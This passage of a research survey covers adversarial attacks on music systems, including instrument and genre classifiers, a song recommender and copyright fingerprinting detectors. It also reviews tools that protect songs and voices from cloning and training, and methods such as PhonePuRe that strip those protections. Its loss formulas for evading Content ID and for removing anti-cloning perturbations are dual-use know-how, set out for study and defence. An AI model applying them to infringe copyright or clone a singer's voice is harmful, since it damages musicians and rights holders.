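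Koerich, Esmaeilpour and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Representation Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, also altered spectrograms, but turned them back into sound using the phases of the original recording. They used 1,000 clips from ten genres. An iterative attack reduced a spectrogram network's accuracy from 75.8% to 11.6%, about what guessing would give. The reconstructed sound also reduced the accuracy of a different network, which took the waveform as input, from about 78% to 34%.

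A single gradient step reduced the spectrogram network's accuracy less than the iterative attack did, but it reduced the waveform network's accuracy more, to only 28%. The iterative attack had probably fitted the spectrogram network too closely. Koerich and colleagues describe the altered music as similar to the original, with a signal-to-noise ratio of about 20 dB. At that level, a listener may well hear the perturbation in quiet passages.

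### A speech attack on an instrument classifier

Prinz and Flexer avoided the problem with spectrograms by optimising the waveform directly, as Carlini and Wagner had done. They trained a network on 599 recordings to choose among 12 labels, including accordion, gong, hi-hat and male singing, and attacked it on another 200. All the recordings were mono, and the researchers had lowered the sampling rate to 16 kHz to save computation.

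The network takes a spectrogram with 100 frequency bands, and Prinz and Flexer calculated gradients through that step as well. They then replaced CTC loss with cross-entropy, the loss they had used to train the classifier:

minimise ‖δ‖² + α · CE( f(x + δ), t ), where CE = −log P(t | x + δ)

Here t is the label the attacker wants and α balances the attack against the size of the perturbation. The loss is about 3.0 if the network gives "accordion" a probability of 0.05, and 0.8 if the probability is 0.45.

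A second version replaced ‖δ‖² with a comparison of spectrograms:

Σᵢ ( ‖Xᵢ − X̂ᵢ‖₁ + ‖log Xᵢ − log X̂ᵢ‖₁ )

X and X̂ are the spectrograms of the original and altered recordings, and i runs over six frame lengths from 64 to 2,048 samples. Long frames separate nearby frequencies, while short ones show more precisely when a sound occurs. The logarithm increases the penalty for noise in quiet parts of the spectrum, but the formula doesn't calculate what the instrument would mask.

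The researchers tried many settings for each attack. They reported the quietest setting that fooled the classifier on at least 150 of the 200 recordings and the quietest that fooled it on at least 180. The table gives their average signal-to-noise ratios.

| Attack | Goal | At least 150 fooled | At least 180 fooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | Any wrong label | −7.7 dB | −24.8 dB (179 fooled) |
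| Projected gradient descent | Any wrong label | 40.1 dB | 16.5 dB |
| Carlini-Wagner with cross-entropy | A chosen label | 44.2 dB | 43.0 dB |
| Carlini-Wagner with spectrogram comparison | A chosen label | 43.8 dB | 39.5 dB |

At 43 dB, the perturbation has about 0.7% of the instrument's typical amplitude. At this level, the adapted speech attack lowered the classifier's accuracy from 83.5% to 9.4%, whereas white noise at a similar level lowered it only to 79%. The single-step attack needed a perturbation with at least six times the instrument's power.

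The attack was probably so quiet because it only had to raise one of 12 scores above the rest. The network also takes each label's highest score over time, so strong evidence for the target at one moment can be enough. Prinz and Flexer stopped each attack as soon as the label changed, after a median of 51 to 66 steps, and the classifier's average confidence in the wrong label was only about 45%. A perturbation that barely works may not survive compression, but they didn't test this.

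They chose recordings of single instruments partly because these make perturbations "easier to hear and hence harder to hide" than polyphonic songs do. This agrees with the masking model, but they did not test it, since the experiment included no polyphonic songs. They provide audio examples but no listening test. They say that perturbations at around 40 dB are either hardly perceptible or sound like quiet high-frequency noise.

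Prinz and Flexer used the attack to test whether an accurate classifier has learned what instruments sound like, and did not present it as a security threat. They conclude that the classifier must rely on something else, because a change that leaves the instrument recognisable to people can change the label. The experiment doesn't identify what the classifier relies on instead.

### Promoting a song in a recommender

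*On End-to-End White-Box Adversarial Attacks in Music Information Retrieval* (Prinz, Flexer and Widmer, 2021) applies the same method to a system where an attacker could gain something. The target is the recommender of FM4 Soundpark, a music discovery site where musicians can upload their own songs. The recommender suggests the five songs that sound most similar to the one a user has selected.

The recommender takes the middle two minutes of each song in mono and computes 20 features per frame. It then describes all the frames with a single Gaussian distribution, which has a mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ. The distance between songs x and t is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of their Gaussians:

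D(x, t) = ½ [ tr(Σₜ⁻¹Σₓ) + (μₜ − μₓ)ᵀ Σₜ⁻¹ (μₜ − μₓ) − 20 + ln(det Σₜ / det Σₓ) ]

The distance is zero if the two Gaussians are identical. The order of the frames makes no difference, as in the x-vector speaker network. Two minutes of sound contain about 2.6 million samples, while the Gaussian has at most 230 distinct values, so the attacker has great freedom in how to change the sound.

The attack exploits a weakness called hubness. When a system measures distances over many dimensions, a few points tend to be close to a great many others. On Soundpark, these hub songs turned up in recommendations again and again, while more than a third of the 15,750 songs were never recommended. To promote a song, the researchers found its nearest hub t and moved the song towards it:

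minimise ‖δ‖² + α · D(x + δ, t)

An average song appears in the recommendations for five others. The table shows how many songs the attack lifted above various higher counts.

| Recommended for more than | Songs above this before the attack | Songs the attack lifted above it | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 songs | 644 | 6,381 (40.5% of the catalogue) | 39.1 dB |
| 50 songs | 203 | 4,313 (27.4%) | 38.8 dB |
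| 100 songs | 32 | 2,357 (15.0%) | 38.7 dB |
| 125 songs | 14 | 2,244 (14.2%) | 38.5 dB |

The attack altered one song at a time and left the rest of the catalogue unchanged. Songs that didn't become hubs were usually still recommended more often, and about 92% of the songs that had never been recommended appeared in at least one list after the attack. This could bring a musician more plays and a larger share of the revenue at other musicians' expense.

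The perturbations were often inaudible, but people could sometimes hear them as high-frequency noise in the quieter passages of a song, where the music masks less. The signal-to-noise ratios were slightly lower than for single instruments. This difference is weak evidence about which kind of sound hides a perturbation better, because the two systems and the attackers' goals also differed.

The attacker needed full knowledge of the recommender and its catalogue. Prinz and colleagues suggest that someone without this knowledge could query the system to find songs it recommends often, but they leave this for future work. *Defending a Music Recommender Against Hubness-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) reports that a defence that directly addresses hubness reduced the success rate of attacks from about 44% to less than 6%.

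### Removing a song's fingerprint

Copyright detectors have to recognise a particular recording even if someone has added noise or uploaded only part of it. Saadatpanah, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Copyright Detection Systems*, attacked a simple version of the fingerprinting method behind Shazam, an app that identifies songs. Shazam's method is one of the few fingerprinting methods known to be in commercial use whose details are public.

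Shazam's method computes a spectrogram and keeps only its peaks, the points that are stronger than everything around them and so tend to survive added noise. According to the University of Maryland's *Attacks on copyright systems*, the method combines pairs of nearby peaks into codes called hashes and looks for the same codes in a database of known songs.

This method contains no trained neural network, but Saadatpanah and colleagues rebuilt it from neural network operations so that they could compute gradients. The first layer smooths the waveform, and the second computes the strength φ at each time and frequency. A max-pooling layer then replaces each value with the largest one in its neighbourhood, and the points whose values don't change are the peaks. The fingerprint ψ is a map with a 1 at every peak and a 0 everywhere else.

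To evade detection, the attacker wants the altered recording to share as few peaks as possible with the original:

minimise Σ φ(x + δ) · ψ(x + δ) · ψ(x), with max|δ| ≤ ε

The sum adds the strengths of the shared peaks. The map ψ jumps between 0 and 1, so gradient descent has no slope to follow, but φ changes smoothly. The optimiser can weaken a shared peak until a neighbouring point becomes stronger, which removes the peak from the map.

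On Saadatpanah and colleagues' own model, the attack removed 90% of the hashes without changing any sample by more than 0.012, on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing 99% required changes of at most 0.038. They call these changes unnoticeable.

### Why did commercial detectors need a louder perturbation?

The same loss gives poor results on an unknown system, because the optimiser can satisfy it by moving each peak to the next point in the spectrogram. Another fingerprinting system may divide time and frequency differently, or tolerate small shifts. Saadatpanah and colleagues therefore designed a loss that forces the peaks to move farther. For each original peak, it is

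max( c − (A − B), 0 )

A is the greatest strength in an area around the old peak, and B is the greatest strength in a smaller area within it, also around the peak. If the old peak has a strength of 8 and is the strongest point in both areas, A and B are equal and the loss is c. With c = 1, the loss reaches zero only when some point outside the smaller area is at least 1 stronger than every point inside it. This requires a much larger change than making a neighbour of strength 7.9 stronger than the peak.

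Saadatpanah and colleagues tested the result on AudioTag, a free music recognition service, and on YouTube's Content ID. The figures below come from their 2019 preprint. The last column gives what the paper calls the ℓ₂ norm. It must be an average over the samples, since an ordinary ℓ₂ norm can't be smaller than the largest sample.

| Perturbation | Largest change to a sample | Average size |
|---|---|---|
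| Removes 99% of hashes in the researchers' model | 0.038 | 0.006 |
| Evades AudioTag | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Evades Content ID | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Random noise that evades AudioTag | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Random noise that evades Content ID | 0.32 | 0.19 |

The average change to the recording was more than three times as large for AudioTag as for the researchers' own model, and about twelve times as large for Content ID. Judging by the largest change alone, AudioTag seems no harder to fool than that model. The white-box attack apparently needed large changes at only a few moments, while the transferred attacks altered most of the recording.

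If silence lies at 0.5 on this scale, a change of 0.10 is a fifth of the largest possible amplitude. The preprint describes the noise for Content ID as "quite noticeable", but the songs remained easy to recognise. It says the noise for AudioTag would be hard to notice, but the 2020 paper's abstract calls the perturbations for both services audible. The preprint reports tests on only two songs, by Stevie Wonder and Kesha, while the later version used top Billboard songs from the previous ten years.

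The loss only partly explains the noise. AudioTag and YouTube keep their methods secret, and the researchers suspect that commercial systems use trained neural networks rather than spectral peaks. The researchers also couldn't know how many matching hashes each service required, so they had to remove more than necessary.

In other respects, copyright detectors are easy targets. The attacker uploads a file, so the perturbation doesn't have to survive a loudspeaker or microphone. Most uploads don't infringe copyright, so the service must avoid false matches. It therefore has to let a recording through when a match is uncertain, and the attacker only has to make the match uncertain enough for that to happen.

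Saadatpanah and colleagues also tried to make the added sound more musical. Their "remix" attack removes the original peaks and adds peaks from a second song, so the result sounds like a mixture of the two. Against Content ID, it needed slightly more energy than the ordinary attack, but they found it sounded more natural. Duan and colleagues later used a related idea, adding instruments to songs to get past YouTube's detector.

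### Rewriting part of a song

*MAIA* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the passages that matter most to the system, rather than adding a perturbation to the whole recording. It cuts them out and fills the gaps by inpainting, in which a generative model, GACELA, uses the music around each gap to produce something that fits.

With full access, the attacker uses gradients to find the parts of the spectrogram that most affect the system's answer. Without it, the attacker silences one short segment C at a time, for example half a second, and measures how much this hurts:

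importance(C) = [ loss without C − loss of the full recording ] / duration of C

The attacker then divides the most important segment into smaller pieces and repeats the test. Suppose silencing half a second of a chorus raises the loss from 0.2 to 1.2. The segment's importance is that increase divided by its length, or 2 per second. If silencing only a quarter-second piece of it raises the loss from 0.2 to 1.0, that piece's importance is 3.2 per second.

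Filling the gap with ordinary music might not change the system's answer, so the attack steers the generator. The white-box version uses the system's gradient to change the new passage, then runs the passage through GACELA again to make it fit its surroundings, repeating both steps up to ten times. The loss as printed would make the correct answer more likely, which contradicts the paper's explanation, so the attack term presumably has the wrong sign. The black-box version uses an evolutionary search that varies GACELA's internal input and keeps the variants that mislead the system most, with a limit of 1,000 queries.

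Liu and colleagues tested the attack on CoverHunter, which identifies cover songs, and on a genre classifier. They aimed to make each system give any wrong answer. One hundred people rated the altered music from 1 (a highly noticeable change) to 5 (no perceivable difference).

| Attack | Access | Cover songs: success | Cover songs: rating | Genre: success | Genre: rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
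| Projected gradient descent | Full | 82.1% | 3.1 | 84.6% | 3.2 |
| Carlini-Wagner | Full | 88.5% | 3.4 | 89.1% | 3.3 |
| MAIA | Full | 92.8% | 4.0 | 93.5% | 3.8 |
| NES, estimated gradients | Outputs only | 70.2% | 2.8 | 65.7% | 2.5 |
| ZOO, estimated gradients | Outputs only | 74.9% | 3.0 | 72.4% | 3.0 |
| MAIA | Outputs only | 80.1% | 3.6 | 77.9% | 3.3 |

MAIA did better than the other attacks on both measures, but its ratings don't support the claim that the changes are "largely imperceptible". An average of 4.0 means many listeners noticed something, and the average was only 3.3 for the black-box attack on genre. The paper gives no ratings for unaltered pairs, which would show how often people reported a difference when there was none.

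The comparison may also favour MAIA. Liu and colleagues limited the white-box attacks to ten steps, while Prinz and Flexer's version of Carlini and Wagner's attack typically needed more than 50. With more steps, the older attack might have succeeded more often or with less noise.

The success rates are uncertain. The paper's text gives 93.5% and 94.5% for the white-box attack, but its table gives 92.8% and 93.5%. More seriously, the paper reports that the genre classifier still got 46.6% of the clips right after the attack, whereas a 93.5% success rate would leave at most 6.5% right. Either the two figures use different definitions or one of them is wrong.

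### Can these systems be defended?

Adversarial training also helps music systems. *Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack* tests it on the same two tasks and measures each system's performance against the worst of several attacks. For cover songs, the measure is mean average precision, which is 1 if the system ranks every true version of a song above all other songs.

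| Training | Cover songs, clean | Cover songs, attacked | Genre accuracy, clean | Genre accuracy, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.845 | 0.021 | 82.8% | 3.5% |
| Adversarial, cap on the perturbation's size | 0.820 | 0.315 | 80.5% | 33.0% |
| Adversarial, limit on the perceptual model's distance | 0.835 | 0.535 | 81.8% | 46.5% |

The best defence trained the genre classifier on changes that the team's perceptual model rated as small. It lowered performance on clean music by only about one percentage point, but the classifier still misclassified more than half of the attacked clips.

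A model's design may also affect how well it resists attacks. *Are Inherently Interpretable Models More Robust?* (2025) compared two systems that recognise emotions in music, one designed to rely on features that people can interpret. The interpretable system could be more robust than the other, and about as robust as an adversarially trained system while needing less computation than that system.

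### Which parts of the speech attack carry over?

Gradient optimisation on the waveform works almost unchanged for systems that analyse music. Prinz and Flexer kept Carlini and Wagner's penalty on the perturbation's energy, but they didn't need to tighten the limit on the perturbation gradually because the first successful one was already quiet. The loss and target have to change with each system, and the new loss is often simpler than CTC loss.

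Findings on transfer between speech recognisers don't carry over directly to music systems. Carlini and Wagner's perturbations failed on every other DeepSpeech model when the target was an unrelated command, while Koerich's fooled a second genre classifier and Saadatpanah's evaded two commercial services. But the attacks on music only had to cause a wrong answer or a missed match, and untargeted attacks transfer much better in speech too, so these results don't show that music systems are more alike than speech recognisers. A fairer comparison would test whether a perturbation that makes one music classifier output a chosen label, such as "accordion", makes another output the same label.

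Measures of audibility carry over least well from speech to music. If a generator replaces half a second of guitar with a different but equally plausible half-second, the signal-to-noise ratio for that passage can be very low even though nothing sounds wrong. Counting the changed frequencies is no better. *I Guess That's Why They Call it the Blues* (2026) reports that changing no more than 1,000 of a clip's roughly 240,000 frequency components (0.4%) could alter the classification 99% of the time, but a listener could easily hear a change to a single strong component.

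The attacks by Prinz and Flexer and by Saadatpanah, and the MAIA attack, don't use the masking thresholds that made the best speech attacks hard to hear, so they don't show how much adversarial noise a dense song could mask.

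## Can such perturbations protect songs from AI training and voice cloning?

A song's owner can use the same techniques against AI systems that copy music. Before releasing a song, the owner adds a perturbation meant to stop them from cloning the singer's voice, reworking the song or learning from it. The owner is now the defender, and the attacker is anyone who tries to remove the perturbation. The fragility that hampers attacks on speech recognisers therefore weakens the owner's protection.

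A protective perturbation can aim either to spoil a particular use of the song, such as cloning its singer or turning it into game music, or to make the song useless for training. In the first case, the system's parameters stay fixed while it processes the song, so the task resembles an attack on speaker identification. The second case calls for a different method, because a model's parameters change throughout training and the song's owner can't control them.

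### Noise that leaves nothing to learn

*Unlearnable Examples* (2021) proposed error-minimising noise and tried it in a case study on face recognition. A model learns by correcting its errors, so it learns almost nothing from an example that it already predicts correctly. The owner therefore looks for noise that makes the loss as low as possible:

minimise over θ and δ: E[ ℓ(f_θ(x + δ), y) ], with max|δ| ≤ ε

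This is the formula for adversarial training, except that the perturbation minimises the loss instead of maximising it. The owner doesn't have the developer's model, so θ stands for the parameters of a substitute that the owner trains while computing the noise.

HarmonyCloak, a tool from the University of Tennessee, applies this idea to music. According to *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (2025), it focuses on instrumental music and on models that predict each value in a sequence from the p values before it. If x′ = x + δ is the protected piece, the noise has to

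minimise Σₜ ℓ( f_θ(x′ₜ₋₁, …, x′ₜ₋ₚ), x′ₜ )

Suppose the model predicts 0.300 and the next value is 0.310. With a squared-error loss, the correction to the parameters is proportional to the error, which is 0.010. If the noise lowers the next value to 0.301, the error and the correction both shrink to a tenth. The music has changed very little, but the model learns much less from it.

A perturbation's success against a trained speech recogniser is no evidence that it will prevent a model from learning. Carlini and Wagner made a trained recogniser give the wrong output for one recording, and they could check the result at once. Error-minimising noise makes a model do unusually well on the protected recording. Any harm to the model appears only after training, if it cannot produce similar music, so testing the noise requires training a model on protected songs.

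A developer can also defeat the noise with adversarial training. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) points out that adversarial perturbations can still raise the loss on protected data considerably. Adversarial training adds such perturbations, which gives the model errors to correct, so it learns from the data. The paper proposes noise that keeps the loss low even under the added perturbation that raises it most. Computing this noise requires a maximisation inside the two minimisations.

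### Protecting a singer's voice and lyrics

The most detailed evidence on songs concerns singing-voice conversion, which makes an existing song sound as if a different singer performed it. The system takes the words and melody from one recording, the source, and the voice from recordings of another singer, the target. It has separate encoders for lyrics, pitch and the singer's identity, and a decoder that combines their outputs into a new vocal.

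An owner can't know in advance whether someone will use a song as the source or the target. *SongBsAb* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) therefore presents a perturbation designed to disrupt both uses. The result should sound like another singer if the protected song is the target, and have the wrong words if it is the source.

For the singer's identity, they minimise

cos( Θ(x), Θ(x₀) ) − λ · cos( Θ(x), d )

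Here x₀ is the original vocal, x is the protected one and Θ is the identity encoder. The first term moves the vocal away from its own singer. The second moves it towards d, the average embedding of a singer of the opposite gender, because listeners notice a change of gender more easily. Chen and colleagues pick the available singer whose voice is least similar to the original. For the lyrics, another loss pulls the lyric encoder's output towards its outputs for ten vocals with different words, and does the same for the simpler acoustic features from which the encoder derives the lyrics.

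Chen and colleagues give three reasons why songs are harder to protect than speech. Tools for speech protect only the speaker's identity, while a song's owner also has rights in the words and the melody. People listen to songs for pleasure and expect better sound quality than they do from speech. The perturbation also has to mislead two kinds of encoder, and either may differ from the one the owner used to compute the perturbation.

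In a song, the accompaniment also helps mask the perturbation. At each moment and frequency, SongBsAb uses the higher of two masking thresholds, the voice's or the backing track's. If the voice can hide 20 dB and the backing track 35 dB, the perturbation may reach 35 dB. SongBsAb penalizes anything above the higher threshold, using a penalty like Qin and colleagues'.

The main tests covered four conversion systems and two collections of singing, one Chinese and one English, with 2,000 source-target pairs from each. The table shows the results for one system on the Chinese singing. AntiFake and AttackVC are tools for protecting speech.

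| Protection | Similarity to the target singer | Word error rate of the lyrics | PESQ of the protected target song |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.54 | 13.9% | – |
| AttackVC, adapted | 0.24 | 13.1% | 1.3 |
| AntiFake | 0.15 | 13.2% | 3.1 |
| SongBsAb | 0.05 | 76.1% | 3.9 |

The researchers counted an imitation as successful if the similarity was at least 0.41, so AntiFake already brought the average well below the threshold. SongBsAb's clearest advantages over AntiFake are that it disrupts the lyrics and degrades the song less.

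Across all the systems and collections, SongBsAb reduced the rate of successful conversions, meaning those with both the right voice and the right words, by 97–99%. These figures probably show the drop among conversions that had worked without protection. The paper's formula divides by all the pairs tested, but a 99% drop would then require almost every unprotected conversion to have a word error rate no higher than the average, which is implausible.

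Neither collection contains accompaniment, so the researchers paired every vocal with an excerpt from the same backing track, "Amazing Grace", regardless of the song. Their results therefore show that a second masker can help, but not how well the backing track of a real pop or rock song would hide the perturbation.

### What listeners noticed

Chen and colleagues also ran three listening tests on the Chinese songs, with 120 people in each. In the first, listeners judged 97% of the time that a conversion made from a protected vocal had a different singer from the target. The figure was 91% when the owner had used different encoders from those in the conversion system. But it was 39% even for unprotected vocals, so voice conversion did not always produce a convincing imitation.

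Lyrics were less well protected. In more than 71% of answers, people described the words as unclear or at least partly different, compared with 7% without protection. With unfamiliar encoders the figure fell to 56%, so people could often still recognise the words.

In the third test, people listened to full songs with the backing track and said whether they heard any noise. They called the protected songs clean less often than the originals, though most answers indicated that any noise did not affect their enjoyment. The study supports the claim that the protection leaves songs enjoyable, but not the claim that it is inaudible.

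### Tools for whole pieces of music

HarmonyCloak has received much of the press attention. The composer Mischa Dohler writes on his blog that its developers tested it with 31 volunteers and three music generators. The technology news site New Atlas reports that HarmonyCloak can tailor its noise to one model or make it work on several, including models that don't exist yet. The claim about future models is hard to test, and there is little reason to expect it to hold for all of them, because the song's owner computes the noise on particular models. Meta's MusicGen generator learns from audio tokens, and many of these may stay the same after a small change to the sound.

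A tool designed only to disrupt training may also do nothing to stop a trained model from editing a song. MusicShield's developers criticise HarmonyCloak for this. Their own perturbation moves the song's features towards those of another track, so that edits resemble that track. They compute it with a masking model and optimise it to survive MP3 compression, equalisation and pitch changes. They report tests on four generators and user studies with 470 music professionals and enthusiasts.

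MusicShield's training tests used either the original or the protected version of an entire music collection, with all the protected songs steered towards one shared track. The results therefore show what happens if every owner protects their songs and uses the same target. A company training a generator would more likely have a mixture of protected and unprotected music, so its model could still learn from the unprotected songs.

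*My Music My Choice*, from Binghamton University and the startup Cauth AI, protects vocals from cloning. Its abstract reports an STOI (speech intelligibility) score of 0.944 for the protected vocals and 0.558 for the cloned output, and claims that the protection lasts when the vocals are mixed back into the song. These scores don't show whether people can hear the perturbation or recognise the cloned singer. According to Binghamton University's *Deepfake songs are exploding. This tool shuts them down* (2026), the team had tested 150 tracks and still planned larger tests and a comparison with similar tools.

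The musician Benn Jordan demonstrated his Poisonify concept in a video, not in a controlled study. The music technology site CDM describes his idea that distributors might license the technology to reassure musicians who fear streaming will expose their work to AI training. The website AI Musicpreneur reports that he uploaded original songs to several services, then versions protected with HarmonyCloak and Poisonify. Suno, a commercial song generator, then produced poor continuations of the protected songs, and MusicGen crashed.

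These results suggest that protected files can disrupt finished systems, but the report gives no number of songs and no ratings by people who didn't know which version they were hearing. A crash might also have an unrelated cause, such as a problem with the file. Jordan also claims that a model trained on many protected files gets worse at identifying instruments in all music, but uploading songs to a finished service can't test that.

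### Can someone remove the protection?

Chen and colleagues tested SongBsAb against MP3 and AAC compression, noise, and AudioPure, which uses a diffusion model to clean audio. Protection still reduced the rate of fully successful conversions by at least 87%, but a conversion counts as fully successful only if both the voice and the words are right. For the voice alone, the smallest reduction was only about 52%. This lower figure is the one that matters to the singer, because someone who wants to clone the voice can take the words from an unprotected song.

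Some of the remaining protection may also come from the processing itself. As Chen and colleagues note, compression, noise and AudioPure lower the quality of a vocal, and poor input leads to poor conversions. Lost quality may also explain part of the result in their loudspeaker test, in which SongBsAb still reduced success by 85–92% when a phone two metres away recorded the music. A cloner with a cleaning method that does less damage to the vocal might therefore be much more successful.

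Tests on speech support this concern. In *De-AntiFake*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2025), who were not proposing a protection of their own, tried to remove three existing ones and then clone the voices with six systems. The table shows how often a speaker verification system accepted the clones as the real speaker. The tests used only recordings whose clones fooled at least one of two such systems when made from unprotected speech.

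| Protection | No removal | Simple processing (WaveGuard) | AudioPure | PhonePuRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntiFake | 15.2% | 15.9% | 40.1% | 66.0% |
| AttackVC | 10.8% | 31.7% | 73.4% | 75.0% |
| VoiceGuard | 3.6% | 26.2% | 65.6% | 72.3% |

Simple processing left much of the protection in place, but the diffusion models removed most of it. Fan and colleagues' own method, PhonePuRe, first cleans the recording with a diffusion model, which removes much of the perturbation but also blurs details of the voice. A second diffusion model then restores those details, guided by a transcript that shows when each speech sound occurs.

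The second model learns from clean recordings and the first model's processed versions of them. It needs no examples of protected speech, because the first model makes clean and protected recordings look similar. Fan and colleagues assume that the transcript remains reliable because the protections disturb the voice and not the words. SongBsAb does disturb the words, but a cloner could often look up the lyrics. Nobody in these studies tested PhonePuRe on singing, so the threat to protected songs is plausible but hasn't been demonstrated.

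Knowing about the removal method didn't help the protector much. When Fan and colleagues optimised AttackVC's perturbation to survive PhonePuRe, using approximate gradients and averaging over up to 15 random runs, the second verification system still accepted more than 80% of the clones. This may be partly because useful gradients are hard to compute through two diffusion models, so a better approximation could help the protector.

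HarmonyCloak's developers, responding to the objection that AI models will simply adapt, say the tool works differently for every song, New Atlas reports. An attacker would need to know the settings for each track, which they say would make removal hard on a large scale. This variation may stop someone from subtracting a known noise pattern, but it is a weak defense against a cleaner such as PhonePuRe, which requires no information about the perturbation.

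### Making the protection harder to remove

Two recent speech tools try to make the perturbation resemble part of the recording. Liu, Dong and colleagues, in *SpeechShield*, argue that denoisers remove earlier perturbations easily because these have little connection with the features that define a voice. A voiced sound has strong harmonics, at multiples of its pitch, with much less energy between them. SpeechShield weakens this contrast by raising the spectral flatness:

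flatness = geometric mean of the magnitudes / arithmetic mean of the magnitudes

For four neighbouring frequencies with magnitudes 8, 1, 1 and 1, the flatness is 1.68 / 2.75, or 0.61. If the perturbation raises the three weak ones to 4, the flatness rises to 0.95, which makes it harder for a denoiser to isolate the voice.

Liu and colleagues cleaned protected recordings and then trained a speech synthesiser on them. The table gives the similarity between the synthesised voice and the real one. For recordings that contained only random noise and were not cleaned, the similarity was 0.47.

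| Protection | After Demucs | After AudioPure | After PhonePuRe |
|---|---|---|---|
| AntiFake | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| SafeSpeech | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| SpeechShield | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.27 |

After PhonePuRe was applied, AntiFake protected the voice no better than random noise. SpeechShield protected it much better in its developers' own tests, but PhonePuRe still more than doubled the similarity from 0.11. The protection also damages the recording more than most musicians would accept. A program that predicts listeners' ratings gave speech protected at the default setting 2.12 for naturalness, compared with 3.23 for speech with random noise.

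*SceneGuard* (2025) adds audible background noise that suits the scene. It reports that the protection survives MP3 compression and even becomes stronger after denoising. Street noise may be acceptable in a voice message but would be a flaw in most songs.

### What happened with images

Visual artists have had such tools for longer. In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, three tools meant to stop image generators from imitating an artist's style. They trained Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, on 18 protected pictures by each of ten artists. Before training, they treated the pictures with noise, a diffusion model or an upscaler, a program that enlarges images. They also tried a more complex method that used the model's gradients.

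People then compared the resulting images with imitations based on unprotected art, and Hönig and colleagues concluded that anyone could easily get past all three protections. Even before they tried to remove the perturbations, Glaze was much less effective when they used a standard training script instead of the one from Glaze's own tests.

Their broader argument applies to music too. Once somebody has downloaded a protected work, its owner can't change the perturbation in that copy, while the downloader can wait for better removal tools. The owner therefore has to anticipate every future method, because any one that works defeats the protection. In response to the study, Glaze's developers released version 2.1, which protects against the specific methods that Hönig and colleagues described. This helps artists with pictures they publish afterwards, but it can't update copies that others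 already have.

The practical finding is less certain for songs than the argument about timing. In Fan and colleagues' speech tests, simple processing often failed to remove protection that diffusion models removed. But diffusion models for cleaning speech are now available, so the difference may only mean that copying a protected voice takes more effort.

### Unknown models, full mixes and cost

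Much of the protection also depends on knowing which system the copier will use. When the protector had access to the cloning system, verification accepted 2–6% of the clones of speech protected with AntiFake. For two systems the protector had no access to, Fan and colleagues found acceptance rates of 43% and 33%, even though no one had tried to remove the perturbation. SongBsAb is designed to reduce this dependence by optimising over several encoders at once. It also discourages perturbations that work only when all their parts act together, because a different encoder might respond to some parts and not others. Both measures helped in tests with 13 further encoders.

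A copier with more resources can retrain the conversion system instead of removing the perturbation from the song. In Chen and colleagues' strongest test of this kind, the copier retrained the encoders to treat protected and clean vocals alike, then adapted the decoder. SongBsAb then reduced successful conversions by only 68.9%, so roughly three in ten still worked.

Preparing a commercial recording for voice cloning might also weaken its protection. SongBsAb's main tests keep the voice and accompaniment in separate channels, but a commercial stereo recording mixes them. To clone the singer, a copier first has to separate the voice with software, which may remove or alter the perturbation. Demucs, which Liu and colleagues used to clean audio in their tests, belongs to a family of programs developed to split songs into vocals and instruments.

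Computing a perturbation takes minutes. SongBsAb needed an average of 287 seconds per vocal on an Nvidia 2080 Ti, an older graphics card. Liu and colleagues cite another method that takes about 300 seconds for 15 seconds of speech. At that rate, a three-and-a-half-minute song would take 70 minutes. Chen and colleagues argue that speed hardly matters because an owner has to do this only once, before release. It matters more to someone protecting a large catalogue. *Silence-the-Mimic* (2026) reports that enforcing the masking limit directly sped up speech protection by up to 45.3 times, because it avoids a long search for the right balance between protection and sound quality.

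Copies downloaded before a song was protected remain unprotected. Chen and colleagues advise owners to replace the versions on every platform they control and to pursue pirated copies. They also found that SongBsAb still disrupted the singer's identity when only a small share of the target recordings were protected, because conversion systems usually combine several recordings of a singer. This helps against someone who collects a singer's songs indiscriminately, but not against someone who uses only unprotected copies.
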